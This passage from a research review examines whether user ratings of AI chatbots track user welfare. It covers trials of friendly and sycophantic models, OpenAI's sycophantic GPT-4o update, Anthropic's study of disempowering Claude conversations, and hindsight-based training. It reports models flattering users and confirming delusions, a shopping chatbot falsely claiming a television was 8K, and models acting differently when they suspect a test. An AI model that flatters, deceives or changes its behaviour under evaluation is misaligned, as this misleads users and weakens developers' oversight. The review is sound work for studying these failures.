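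A developer who judged these models on the first conversation would overestimate the lasting appeal of friendliness nearly threefold. Waiting a month would reduce the error, but the developer would still choose the friendly models because they were still ahead. The wording of the question mattered more, since users rated the friendly models higher on engagement throughout but not on helpfulness.

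Appeal and attachment both peaked at a friendliness dose of 0.5, and people liked the full dose less. The researchers also scored 100 existing models on the same scale, and the median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, fairly close to the peak. The main comparison is therefore between models at least as friendly as typical products and models much colder than those products.

The steering affected sycophancy as well as friendliness. On a separate test, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, in line with the finding that training models for warmth makes them more sycophantic. Some of the model's appeal may therefore have come from its tendency to agree with users.

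### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the urge to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a person can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking with the daily ratings of how engaging and likeable the model was, and wanting with a weekly question about how sad people were that the week's conversations had finished. They estimated whether each person's scores rose or fell over the month.

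| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers treat the 23% who wanted the model more but liked it less as showing signs of dependency. This pattern was more common with the relationship-seeking models. They express the difference as a number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed to something for one more person to be affected:

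$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{p_{\text{seeking}} - p_{\text{avoiding}}} = 23$$

The two $p$s are the shares of people who showed the pattern, so they differed by a little over 4 percentage points. The number fell to 11 when the researchers compared people who discussed personal topics with a friendly model to people who discussed policy with an impersonal one.

The figure of 23 is very uncertain. It comes from a one-sided test with a p-value of 0.025, which implies a two-sided 95% interval from about zero to 9 percentage points, or from no extra cases to one for every 11 or 12 people.

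"Dependency" is also a strong word for what the researchers measured. They sorted people by the direction of each trend, not its size, so someone whose ratings fell slightly and who became slightly sadder would count as dependent. Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the model, and it is normal to miss something that is ending. But people felt less understood over the weeks, especially with the friendly models, and one would expect the opposite if a friendship were deepening.

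One measure of attachment relied on behavior instead of self-report. At the end, participants could leave or spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% said goodbye. The rate was highest for moderately friendly models, but the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not differ significantly overall. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other levels of friendliness, so some may have hoped for a kinder reply.

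The researchers ran a second study to find out what a month of conversations adds. In it, 1,506 people had a single session and answered the health questions again about a month later. People who had discussed policy for a month had slightly better emotional health than this group, and people who had discussed personal topics for a month had about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that personal conversations might take up time that people could have spent on something better for them.

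This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies. Both groups came from the same pool, but people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ from those who sign up for a single conversation. Within the month-long trial, the researchers did assign topics randomly, and the personal group finished 0.06 standard deviations below the policy group on emotional health. That small gap might be temporary, since participants answered the health questions in the same session as their last conversation, and some had just been discussing their problems.

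### Advice that people follow

A temporary dip of this kind appeared in another trial from the UK AI Security Institute. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes and questioned them again two to three weeks later. Most participants discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Right after the conversation, the advice group's well-being was 0.09 standard deviations below the hobby group's. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 and no longer distinguishable from zero.

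About 76% of people in the advice group said they had followed the model's advice. So did about 60% of the hobby group, which suggests people counted many minor suggestions as advice. But people also followed more than 60% of the advice that an AI grader considered high-stakes. After controlling for how strongly people intended to follow the advice, their ratings of its value did not predict whether they followed it.

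People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was equally true in the hobby group. The most likely explanation is that people who act on suggestions, or say they do, also tend to report feeling better.

The advice may still have been useful. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial can only show that advice did no more for well-being than a chat about hobbies. Good advice may also barely change the well-being score, which combined questionnaires on mood, depression, anxiety and similar matters. Someone who apologizes to their sister for missing the wedding might repair an important relationship and still give nearly the same answers about sleep and worry.

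Giving the model information about people's circumstances helped slightly. With this information, 78% of people followed its advice, compared with 74% without it, and well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 standard deviations higher, but the personalised group did no better than the hobby group. Kirk and colleagues also tested personalisation by giving half of the models a memory of earlier conversations, and found no effect on ratings or health.

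Google DeepMind tested personalisation in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people talked to a model about relationships every day for five days. One group's model had no personal information, another's had summaries of earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire. How competent and useful people found the model, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, although personalisation did affect how they shared information and sought advice. The trial was more about attitudes to AI than health, but it gives another reason to be careful with first impressions, since a user's opinion of a model changes with use even when the model stays the same.

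### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), including some of the researchers who studied warm models, recruited 1,364 US adults for a three-week trial of sycophancy, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Three groups had 12 conversations each with GPT-4o, which agreed with users in one group, stayed neutral in another and challenged them in the third. A fourth group had no AI. The conversations were about situations in which the user might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

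People felt more understood by the agreeable model than by the neutral one. They also found it more helpful, felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to act on its advice. Ratings of friendly models declined steadily in the Oxford trial, but here the feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, and the other ratings stayed level or slipped slightly. Raters would therefore still favor the agreeable model if they were asked about helpfulness or gave their ratings later.

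Users of the agreeable model were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral model, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent as much time with other people as before, and their mood was no different. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the model as to close friends and family.

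The finding on social satisfaction needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Ibrahim and colleagues listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. The data also came from weekly surveys that the group without AI did not take, so we can't tell whether the agreeable model lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The neutral model was blander than an ordinary chatbot because a second pass removed any validating language from its answers.

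In a separate experiment, the same team had 500 people briefly try all three versions, without labels, and choose one to continue with. The agreeable version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it usually said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred the less sycophantic of two bots, but that bot was an ordinary chatbot, which already tended to side with the user.

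### Support from a model or from a person

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester students. Every day, students chatted with a bot called Sam, texted a randomly chosen fellow student or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers designed Sam to be an ideal supportive friend, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after journaling. But loneliness fell only among those who texted another student, and Sam did no better than the journal.

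Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks the missing element may be the chance to give support as well as receive it. Students have plenty of people around them, and the researchers caution that a chatbot might help an isolated person more, such as an elderly person living alone.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, also found little overall effect from the companion app Replika. They assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, and most effects in this field are smaller than that. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their social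 lives, but the researchers did not randomly assign how people saw it.

How people rate AI support also depends on whether they wanted it. In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to talk with one or the other for five minutes. The AI clearly outperformed the human partners only among people who had preferred an AI. An AI judge rated the AI's messages equally empathetic whether or not people had wanted them, so the difference seems to come from the participants rather than the text.

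People who press thumbs-up on a supportive answer have usually chosen to ask a chatbot, so we may learn little from their ratings about someone who would have preferred to talk to a person but had nobody to call.

After talking to an AI, even people who had wanted a human became more willing to choose AI next time. Shi and colleagues looked for the same shift over a longer period, in a trial by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI to discuss a personal issue rose from 25% to 32%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82% to 77% (people could choose both). The change came almost entirely from people who were assigned personal topics or could talk about anything. Participants reported their preferences, not whom they actually confided in.

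*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trial's results on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. People who used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes. Heavy use may be harmful, but participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The March 2025 version also reported effects of the assigned topics and of voice or text. Those claims are weak evidence because the researchers later revised them.

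Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using it is better or worse than not using it. The 981 people were those who remained of the 2,539 who enrolled. Many of the others missed surveys or daily tasks, or sent too few messages. Anyone who found the conversations tedious or upsetting and stopped is therefore likely to be missing from the results.

### Two trials that found benefits

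One conversation with a chatbot can have a measurable effect. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested *overit*, a chatbot for people whose relationship has ended. They assigned 254 adults either to a conversation of about 20 minutes and a survey, or to the survey alone. Among those who completed the follow-up a week later, distress scores had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 points in the control group, a large difference of 0.70 standard deviations. About five weeks after the session, the falls were 9.8 and 7.3 points, and the difference had shrunk to 0.26 standard deviations because the control group had largely caught up.

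Menzel and colleagues structured the conversation to keep the chatbot from simply validating the user. The chatbot first asks what happened, then looks for a painful belief, such as "I'm not good enough", and goes through the evidence for and against it. It then suggests other ways to see the breakup and helps the user put any new insight into words. The researchers found that a single prompt did not work well for this because a model told both to validate and to challenge tends to fall back on validation, so they used one call to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write each reply and another to check whether the user's belief had been identified and challenged.

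A third of the participants had dropped out by the one-week survey, at similar rates in both groups. Those who stayed knew whether they had received help, which could have influenced their answers. The breakups were also 18 months old on average, so the result may not apply to recent ones.

The benefits were broader but smaller in a six-week trial of the well-being app Flourish. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (*AI for Proactive Mental Health*, 2026) gave 486 students at three US institutions either access to the app or a place on a waiting list. The app's chatbot asks how the user feels, talks briefly, then suggests an activity, such as walking, journaling or complimenting someone. Students used it for roughly 5 to 20 minutes a week.

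By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the control group, by 0.33 standard deviations. Their loneliness fell faster, and they did better on belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a general measure of flourishing. Depression, anxiety, stress and negative feelings did not change significantly.

The main tests for the six improved outcomes all had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. The trial tested about a dozen outcomes, and none of these six would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests. Still, it would be surprising for six outcomes to favour the app by chance, unless they largely measure the same thing. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and a third holds shares in it, but researchers without such ties recruited the students and collected the data.

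### Why the results differ

Differences in what the control groups did could explain much of why purpose-built chatbots appeared to help in these trials and general ones didn't.

| Trial | What it compared | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Friendly and impersonal models | No difference in emotional or social health |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Advice and a chat about hobbies | No difference in well-being |
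| UBC | Supportive chatbot and a daily journal | No difference in loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika and word games | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreeable and neutral models | Social satisfaction lower by 0.20 standard deviations |
| Cachia and colleagues | Well-being app and a waiting list | Positive feelings higher by 0.33 standard deviations |
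| Menzel and colleagues | Breakup chatbot and a survey | Distress lower by 0.70 standard deviations, then by 0.26 |

Both trials that found benefits compared a chatbot with nothing, while the others gave the control group another activity or another chatbot. Attention or the expectation of feeling better could be enough to make a group do better than people on a waiting list. If Flourish had been compared with journaling, or Sam with a waiting list, each might have had the opposite result. To settle this, a trial would need to randomly assign people to a purpose-built chatbot, an ordinary one or a simple activity such as journaling.

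Results also depend on which outcome a trial measures. Distress about a breakup is specific and can ease a great deal, while general well-being among ordinary adults has less room to change and is unlikely to shift after one short conversation.

I still expect design to matter, but being purpose-built can't be enough, since Sam was purpose-built too. The researchers designed Sam to listen and validate, whereas the breakup chatbot questions users' beliefs and Flourish prompts them to do something, often with other people. If that is the important difference, then supportiveness alone does little for people after the conversation ends. This explanation fits the results, but no trial has tested it directly.

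### People the trials leave out

Nearly all of these results rely on self-reports, and most participants came from paid research panels. They talked to a model because a study asked them to, so the trials are a poor guide to people who seek out a chatbot on their own late at night. For the same reason, the trials could seldom measure "wanting" in the most natural way, through extra use.

The average results are partly reassuring. In the advice trial, about 6% to 8% of people in each group crossed a screening threshold for depression or anxiety by the follow-up, and the rate was no higher after personal advice than after a chat about hobbies. In the sycophancy trial, the effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties.

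But trials of this size can't detect rare harm. About 800 people used the relationship-seeking models in the Oxford trial. Even if none of them had a serious crisis, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 270, by a common statistical rule of thumb. The trials also had protections that ordinary products may lack. Luettgau and colleagues screened every message for harmful advice before participants saw it. Without the filter, 22 of their 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message.

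None of the trials lasted longer than six weeks. Evidence over longer periods comes from surveys such as *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which questioned users of the companion app Character.AI twice, about a year apart. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people appeared to account for the link. The survey's respondents are closer to the users that the trials miss, but only 439 of the 1,182 answered the second time. The researchers adjusted for the dropout statistically. However, they did not assign people to keep using the app, so some may have turned to it because their social lives were already shrinking.

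## What deployed systems show

Product data covers many of the people that trials miss and provides the clearest evidence of what happens when a company acts on its users' ratings. But companies rarely assign models to users at random and keep most of the data private, so causes are harder to establish.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a more sycophantic one. The new version flattered users, but OpenAI was more concerned that it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The rollout finished on Friday the 25th. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring early use and feedback, the company had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation.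 On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, published on 2 May, explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new use of user feedback, changes to memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. The new use of feedback included an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which OpenAI considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

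OpenAI knew from its own records what it had changed, what its tests had shown and why it had launched, but it was less sure what had caused the sycophancy. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may together have made the model more sycophantic. It believed that they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

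Neither post reports an experiment that would settle the question, such as retraining the same model without the thumbs reward, so the evidence doesn't establish that thumbs-up data alone made ChatGPT sycophantic.

Changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main reward scores an answer that corrects the user 1 point above one that agrees, and three changes each move the gap 0.4 points towards agreement. The correcting answer still leads by 0.6 points after one change and 0.2 after two, but after the third the agreeing answer leads by 0.2. If the starting model agrees 40% of the time and the optimization pressure $\beta$ is 5, the reweighting formula gives an agreement rate of 3% after one change, 20% after two and 64% after all three.

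OpenAI tested the combined model before launch, but none of the tests that decided the launch measured sycophancy. Its offline tests, which cover skills such as mathematics and coding as well as chat and personality, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although the company also checked answers about subjects such as suicide and health. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it.

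Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

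The A/B test may well have measured users' approval accurately. Users liked the model, as participants in several experiments liked agreeable bots, but OpenAI treated their approval as evidence that the model was fit to launch. Feedback also helped reveal the problem within days of the release. OpenAI doesn't break this feedback down, so it isn't clear whether thumbs ratings fell or people complained in other ways.

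OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That extra weight may help less than it seems to, because people in a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues kept rating the agreeable model highly.

The episode is good evidence that a careful company can approve a sycophantic model when users like it. It provides little evidence about user welfare, because OpenAI didn't report what happened to people who took the model's advice during those few days.

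### A week of Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed a much larger range of conversations, drawing on 1.5 million from the consumer version of Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 analysis of what raters reward. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the others were at the University of Toronto and ACS Research Group.

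The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of disempowerment. In the wedding case, a model could distort the user's beliefs by announcing that the sister has surely forgiven them. It could replace the user's value judgements by ruling on whether they are a good sibling, or replace their actions by writing an apology that the user sends without reading.

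The potential for harm does not always lead to harm. The researchers compare it to a patient's dependence on a doctor, who controls the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. Whether the patient is harmed depends on how the doctor behaves. Similarly, an apology that Claude drafts may say exactly what the user means.

Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and ones where the user had malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. The researchers used Clio, an automated tool, to group similar conversations and summarize them without exposing individual users.

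| | Beliefs | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as severe | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | The user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |
| Most common form | Sycophantic validation | Verdicts on someone's character | Complete scripts for the user to send or say |
| Most common subject | What other people think or feel | People in the user's life | Personal relationships |
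| Usual course of the conversation | Escalates | Stays level | Stays level |
| Signs that distortion had occurred | 0.048% of conversations | None found | 0.018% of conversations |

The second, third and fourth rows describe conversations rated moderate or severe. Users had usually asked for the response they got, whether they wanted Claude to confirm a suspicion, say who was right or write a message, and they seldom pushed back. Outright invention was rare. In some of the worst cases, Claude used words like "CONFIRMED" to endorse elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution, and users added to these stories after each reply.

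Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of the first kind daily.

Moderate and severe cases were most common in conversations about personal subjects. They made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on health and wellness and on society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which accounted for around 40% of use. An average over all of Claude's traffic therefore greatly understates the rate in conversations like the one about the wedding.

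Moderate or severe potential was also more common when users were vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. These are correlations, and someone in a crisis may start the conversation with more distorted beliefs.

The exact rates are uncertain. Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale, where answering "mild" every time would come within one level of every rating except "severe". Real cases are also so rare that a few false alarms could greatly inflate the rates. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%. The study probably missed some real cases too, because the first filter dropped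 just over a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The researchers present the results as a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

The figures in the table's last row are probably too low, because they count only conversations in which the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief or acted against their own values. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Others may have felt the same regret but not come back to say so. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret.

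### What these users gave a thumbs-up

The researchers then tested whether users approve of such conversations, using a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of potential, conversations classified as moderate or severe received a larger share of thumbs-up than rated conversations did on average.

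When there were signs that distortion had occurred, conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief still scored above average, but those in which users had acted against their values, or taken on a value judgement that wasn't their own, scored well below average. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low scores to regret, because many of these users had seen what happened after they followed Claude's lead. Users who still held the false belief had no reason to rate the conversation poorly.

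This is the most direct evidence that users can give a thumbs-up to answers that put their judgement at risk, but it doesn't show that they approved because of the risky part. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and there is no record of how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Someone may have liked a long conversation for its patience and practical help, and one overconfident remark about a partner may have made no difference to the rating. The subject doesn't seem to explain the result, since the researchers found the same pattern in every subject. The sample includes only people who chose to leave a rating, and they may differ from other users.

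In the same data, moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, especially from about June 2025. The rise roughly followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, which suggests the new models were not the whole cause. It also occurred within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal conversations can't fully explain it. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or better models may have given people fewer ordinary failures to complain about, so personal conversations made up more of the feedback.

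A final experiment tested a reward model, which Anthropic calls a preference model, that the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers had Opus write 3,600 conversations that might lead a model to take over the user's judgement, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. The researchers then used the preference model to pick the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large samples of those answers.

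Picking answers by the preference model's score did not much change the share that were disempowering. The model therefore didn't show the bias that the thumbs data suggests, but it didn't correct the problem either. If a developer added a second reward that favoured disempowering answers, a neutral main reward would not offset it.

The average may hide opposite effects on different prompts, as Shapira and colleagues found with public reward models. The grader was also unreliable. It sometimes classified two answers with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best", and sometimes for no visible reason. The prompts were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the result doesn't measure how often the preference model rewards such answers in ordinary use.

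### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users objected, and some wrote that they had lost a companion or a source of support. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. The April update alone can't explain this attachment, because OpenAI had withdrawn that update more than three months earlier.

The protest clearly shows that some users strongly preferred GPT-4o, but not how many. People who were content with GPT-5, or hadn't noticed the change, had little reason to write about it. Missing a model also doesn't show that it was good for the person who misses it. Kirk and colleagues found that a person's sadness at losing access can grow while their enjoyment of the conversations falls. Still, losing GPT-4o overnight could have left someone who had come to rely on it worse off, whatever the model's long-term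 effects.

An average rating can easily miss a group like this. If 95 out of 100 users slightly prefer a new model and the other 5 depend on the old one, a preference comparison would favour the new model by 95 votes to 5, because each vote counts the same however much the choice matters to the user.

In April, OpenAI had already acknowledged that with 500 million people using ChatGPT every week, a single default personality "can't capture every preference", and it planned to let users choose from several. This would suit people who want the same advice in a warmer or blunter tone. It would help less when someone picks the most agreeable personality because it avoids a subject they would rather not discuss.

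### What developers report in 2026

Developers now publish some results on sycophancy and well-being in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update the company made in October 2025 with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI estimated that 65% to 80% fewer answers fell short of its standards after the update. Clinicians who reviewed difficult mental health conversations found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o gave.

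The addendum also introduced tests for emotional reliance and mental health, in which a language model checks whether an answer breaks OpenAI's policies, including the one on unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI's August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 added the first tests designed for users under 18. OpenAI also lists mental health tests in which a simulated user tries to draw out bad answers.

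The table gives results for newer models, taken from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and four Anthropic cards, including the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

| Model | Compared with | Reported result | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Earlier Claude models | Similar on well-being overall, but with some worse answers about suicide and self-harm | Anthropic |
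| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Claude Mythos 5 | Mixed, on a set of tests that includes well-being | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5 | About the same on mental health | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Much less sycophancy, but slightly more discouraging answers | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Better on self-harm, and on emotional reliance among users under 18 | OpenAI |
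| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Similar on safety and tone | Google DeepMind |

Claude Sonnet 5's result is the most informative for the wedding question. Anthropic measures both sycophantic answers and "wet blanket" answers, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Sonnet 5 improved markedly on sycophancy but gave slightly more wet-blanket answers. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have seen only the improvement, even if some users who had missed a wedding were now being lectured. The increase was small, so it doesn't show that developers have to accept one fault to avoid the other.

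Some of these results depend on more than the model. Anthropic says it largely dealt with the problems in how Mythos 5 and Fable 5 discussed suicide and self-harm by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. A system prompt can be changed quickly, as OpenAI did in April 2025, but apps that use the same model with a different prompt may not benefit. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for teenage users with its under-18 protections in place, so those tests measure the product more than the model alone.

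GPT-6 Astra improved in all six areas of the tests for teenage users, but emotional reliance wasn't among the largest gains. OpenAI trains the model not to encourage relationships that are exclusive or create dependency with users of any age. With teenagers, it must also avoid romantic roleplay and not present itself as a substitute for real relationships. The tests deliberately use difficult cases, so they can't measure how often ordinary users encounter these problems.

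Google reports less detail on this subject. Google DeepMind gives automated results for safety, tone and unjustified refusals as changes from the previous model. "Tone" could include flattery or preaching, but readers can't tell from a single figure which of these has changed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on harmful manipulation, which is related to sycophancy but different from it, because a model can agree with a user's mistake without trying to change the user's mind.

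Outside researchers can measure sycophancy more finely. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) argues that pass-or-fail safety tests miss milder forms of putting validation ahead of accuracy. His audit scored 8,830 answers from eight versions of Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 on separate five-point scales for sycophancy and truthfulness. Answers A and B would both pass a test for dangerous content. A sycophancy scale could separate them if the grader could tell whether the user deserved the reassurance.

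Test results may also become a poorer guide to ordinary conversations as models get better at recognizing tests. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts had signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. The audit covered general behaviour, so the figure may differ for conversations about personal problems. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little information about how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A model that flatters less when it suspects a test would look less sycophantic in a system card than it is with its users.

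## Tests of other criteria: hindsight, expert rubrics and later outcomes

Shapira and colleagues' agreement penalty adjusts a score after raters have chosen the better answer. Other researchers have tried changing what raters judge, or replacing their overall impression with a criterion closer to user welfare.

### Rating an answer after seeing its consequences

People usually rate an answer before acting on it, so a misleading answer can earn a better rating by making them expect a good outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove this incentive with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, a language model simulates the result, and the rater then judges the conversation. The rest of the training works as in RLHF.

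They tested it mainly on a shopping chatbot. The chatbot has a table of three products' features and prices, while the customer has one firm requirement and must ask which products meet it. In one case, the customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution.

| Television | Price | Resolution in the chatbot's table |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1,860 | 8K |
| Second | $1,010 | Not specified |
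| Third | $1,438 | 8K |

After training on immediate ratings, the chatbot said that the $1,010 television had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. After training with hindsight, it correctly recommended the $1,438 model.

The training data consists of comparisons between two shops' chatbots. Suppose one says it has an 8K television for $1,010 and the other says its cheapest 8K television costs $1,438. A customer who rates them straight after the chat will probably prefer the first. A customer who has bought the cheaper television and found that it isn't 8K will prefer the second, so the false claim no longer earns a reward.

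Liang and colleagues also scored how well each purchase served the customer. An unsuitable product scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable product scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the $1,438 television scores 1 and the $1,860 one scores 0.77. The table shows averages for simulated customers of a chatbot built on Llama-2-7B.

| Training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Value of the purchase |
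|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied when they gave their ratings.

The same pattern appeared when 200 people used chatbots built on a newer model, Llama-3-8B. Right after the chat, they rated the two chatbots almost equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the one with immediate training and 3.69 to the one with hindsight training. Once they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product, was 64% with immediate training and 23% with hindsight training. The initial difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance,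 so a developer relying on immediate ratings would have had no reason to choose the honest, hindsight-trained chatbot.

Llama-3.1-70B played the customer in training and supplied all the preferences, and people took part only in the tests. In a separate check, the model's preference matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. But ten is a small sample, and a judge that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten about once in 20 attempts.

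The results with the smaller simulator suggest that the method doesn't need very accurate simulations, at least for shopping. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator can work without seeing what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by describing a product more favourably.

Simulated outcomes would matter much more for personal advice. A simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but it would have to guess how the sister feels about the missed wedding. If it overestimates every outcome by the same amount, the error cancels when a rater compares two answers, but an error about one particular action doesn't. Suppose ringing the sister helps half of the time, but the simulator predicts that it helps nine times out of ten. Answers that lead people to ring would then get too much credit, and the trained model would push everyone towards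 ringing, including people whose sisters want to be left alone.

Raters can also be satisfied because they never learn what they missed. In another case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it, found that it met the requirement and had no reason to complain, not knowing that the other model was $180 cheaper. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that gives raters full information, which is possible in a simulated shop. But someone who follows Answer A and never rings the sister can't find out how the call would have gone.

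Training on shopping alone slightly affected how often the model changed its answers to suit the user's preferences in a separate test. The rate was 68.5% for the original model, 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training on hindsight ratings. The method's effect on sycophancy in personal advice is still unknown.

### Criteria written by clinicians

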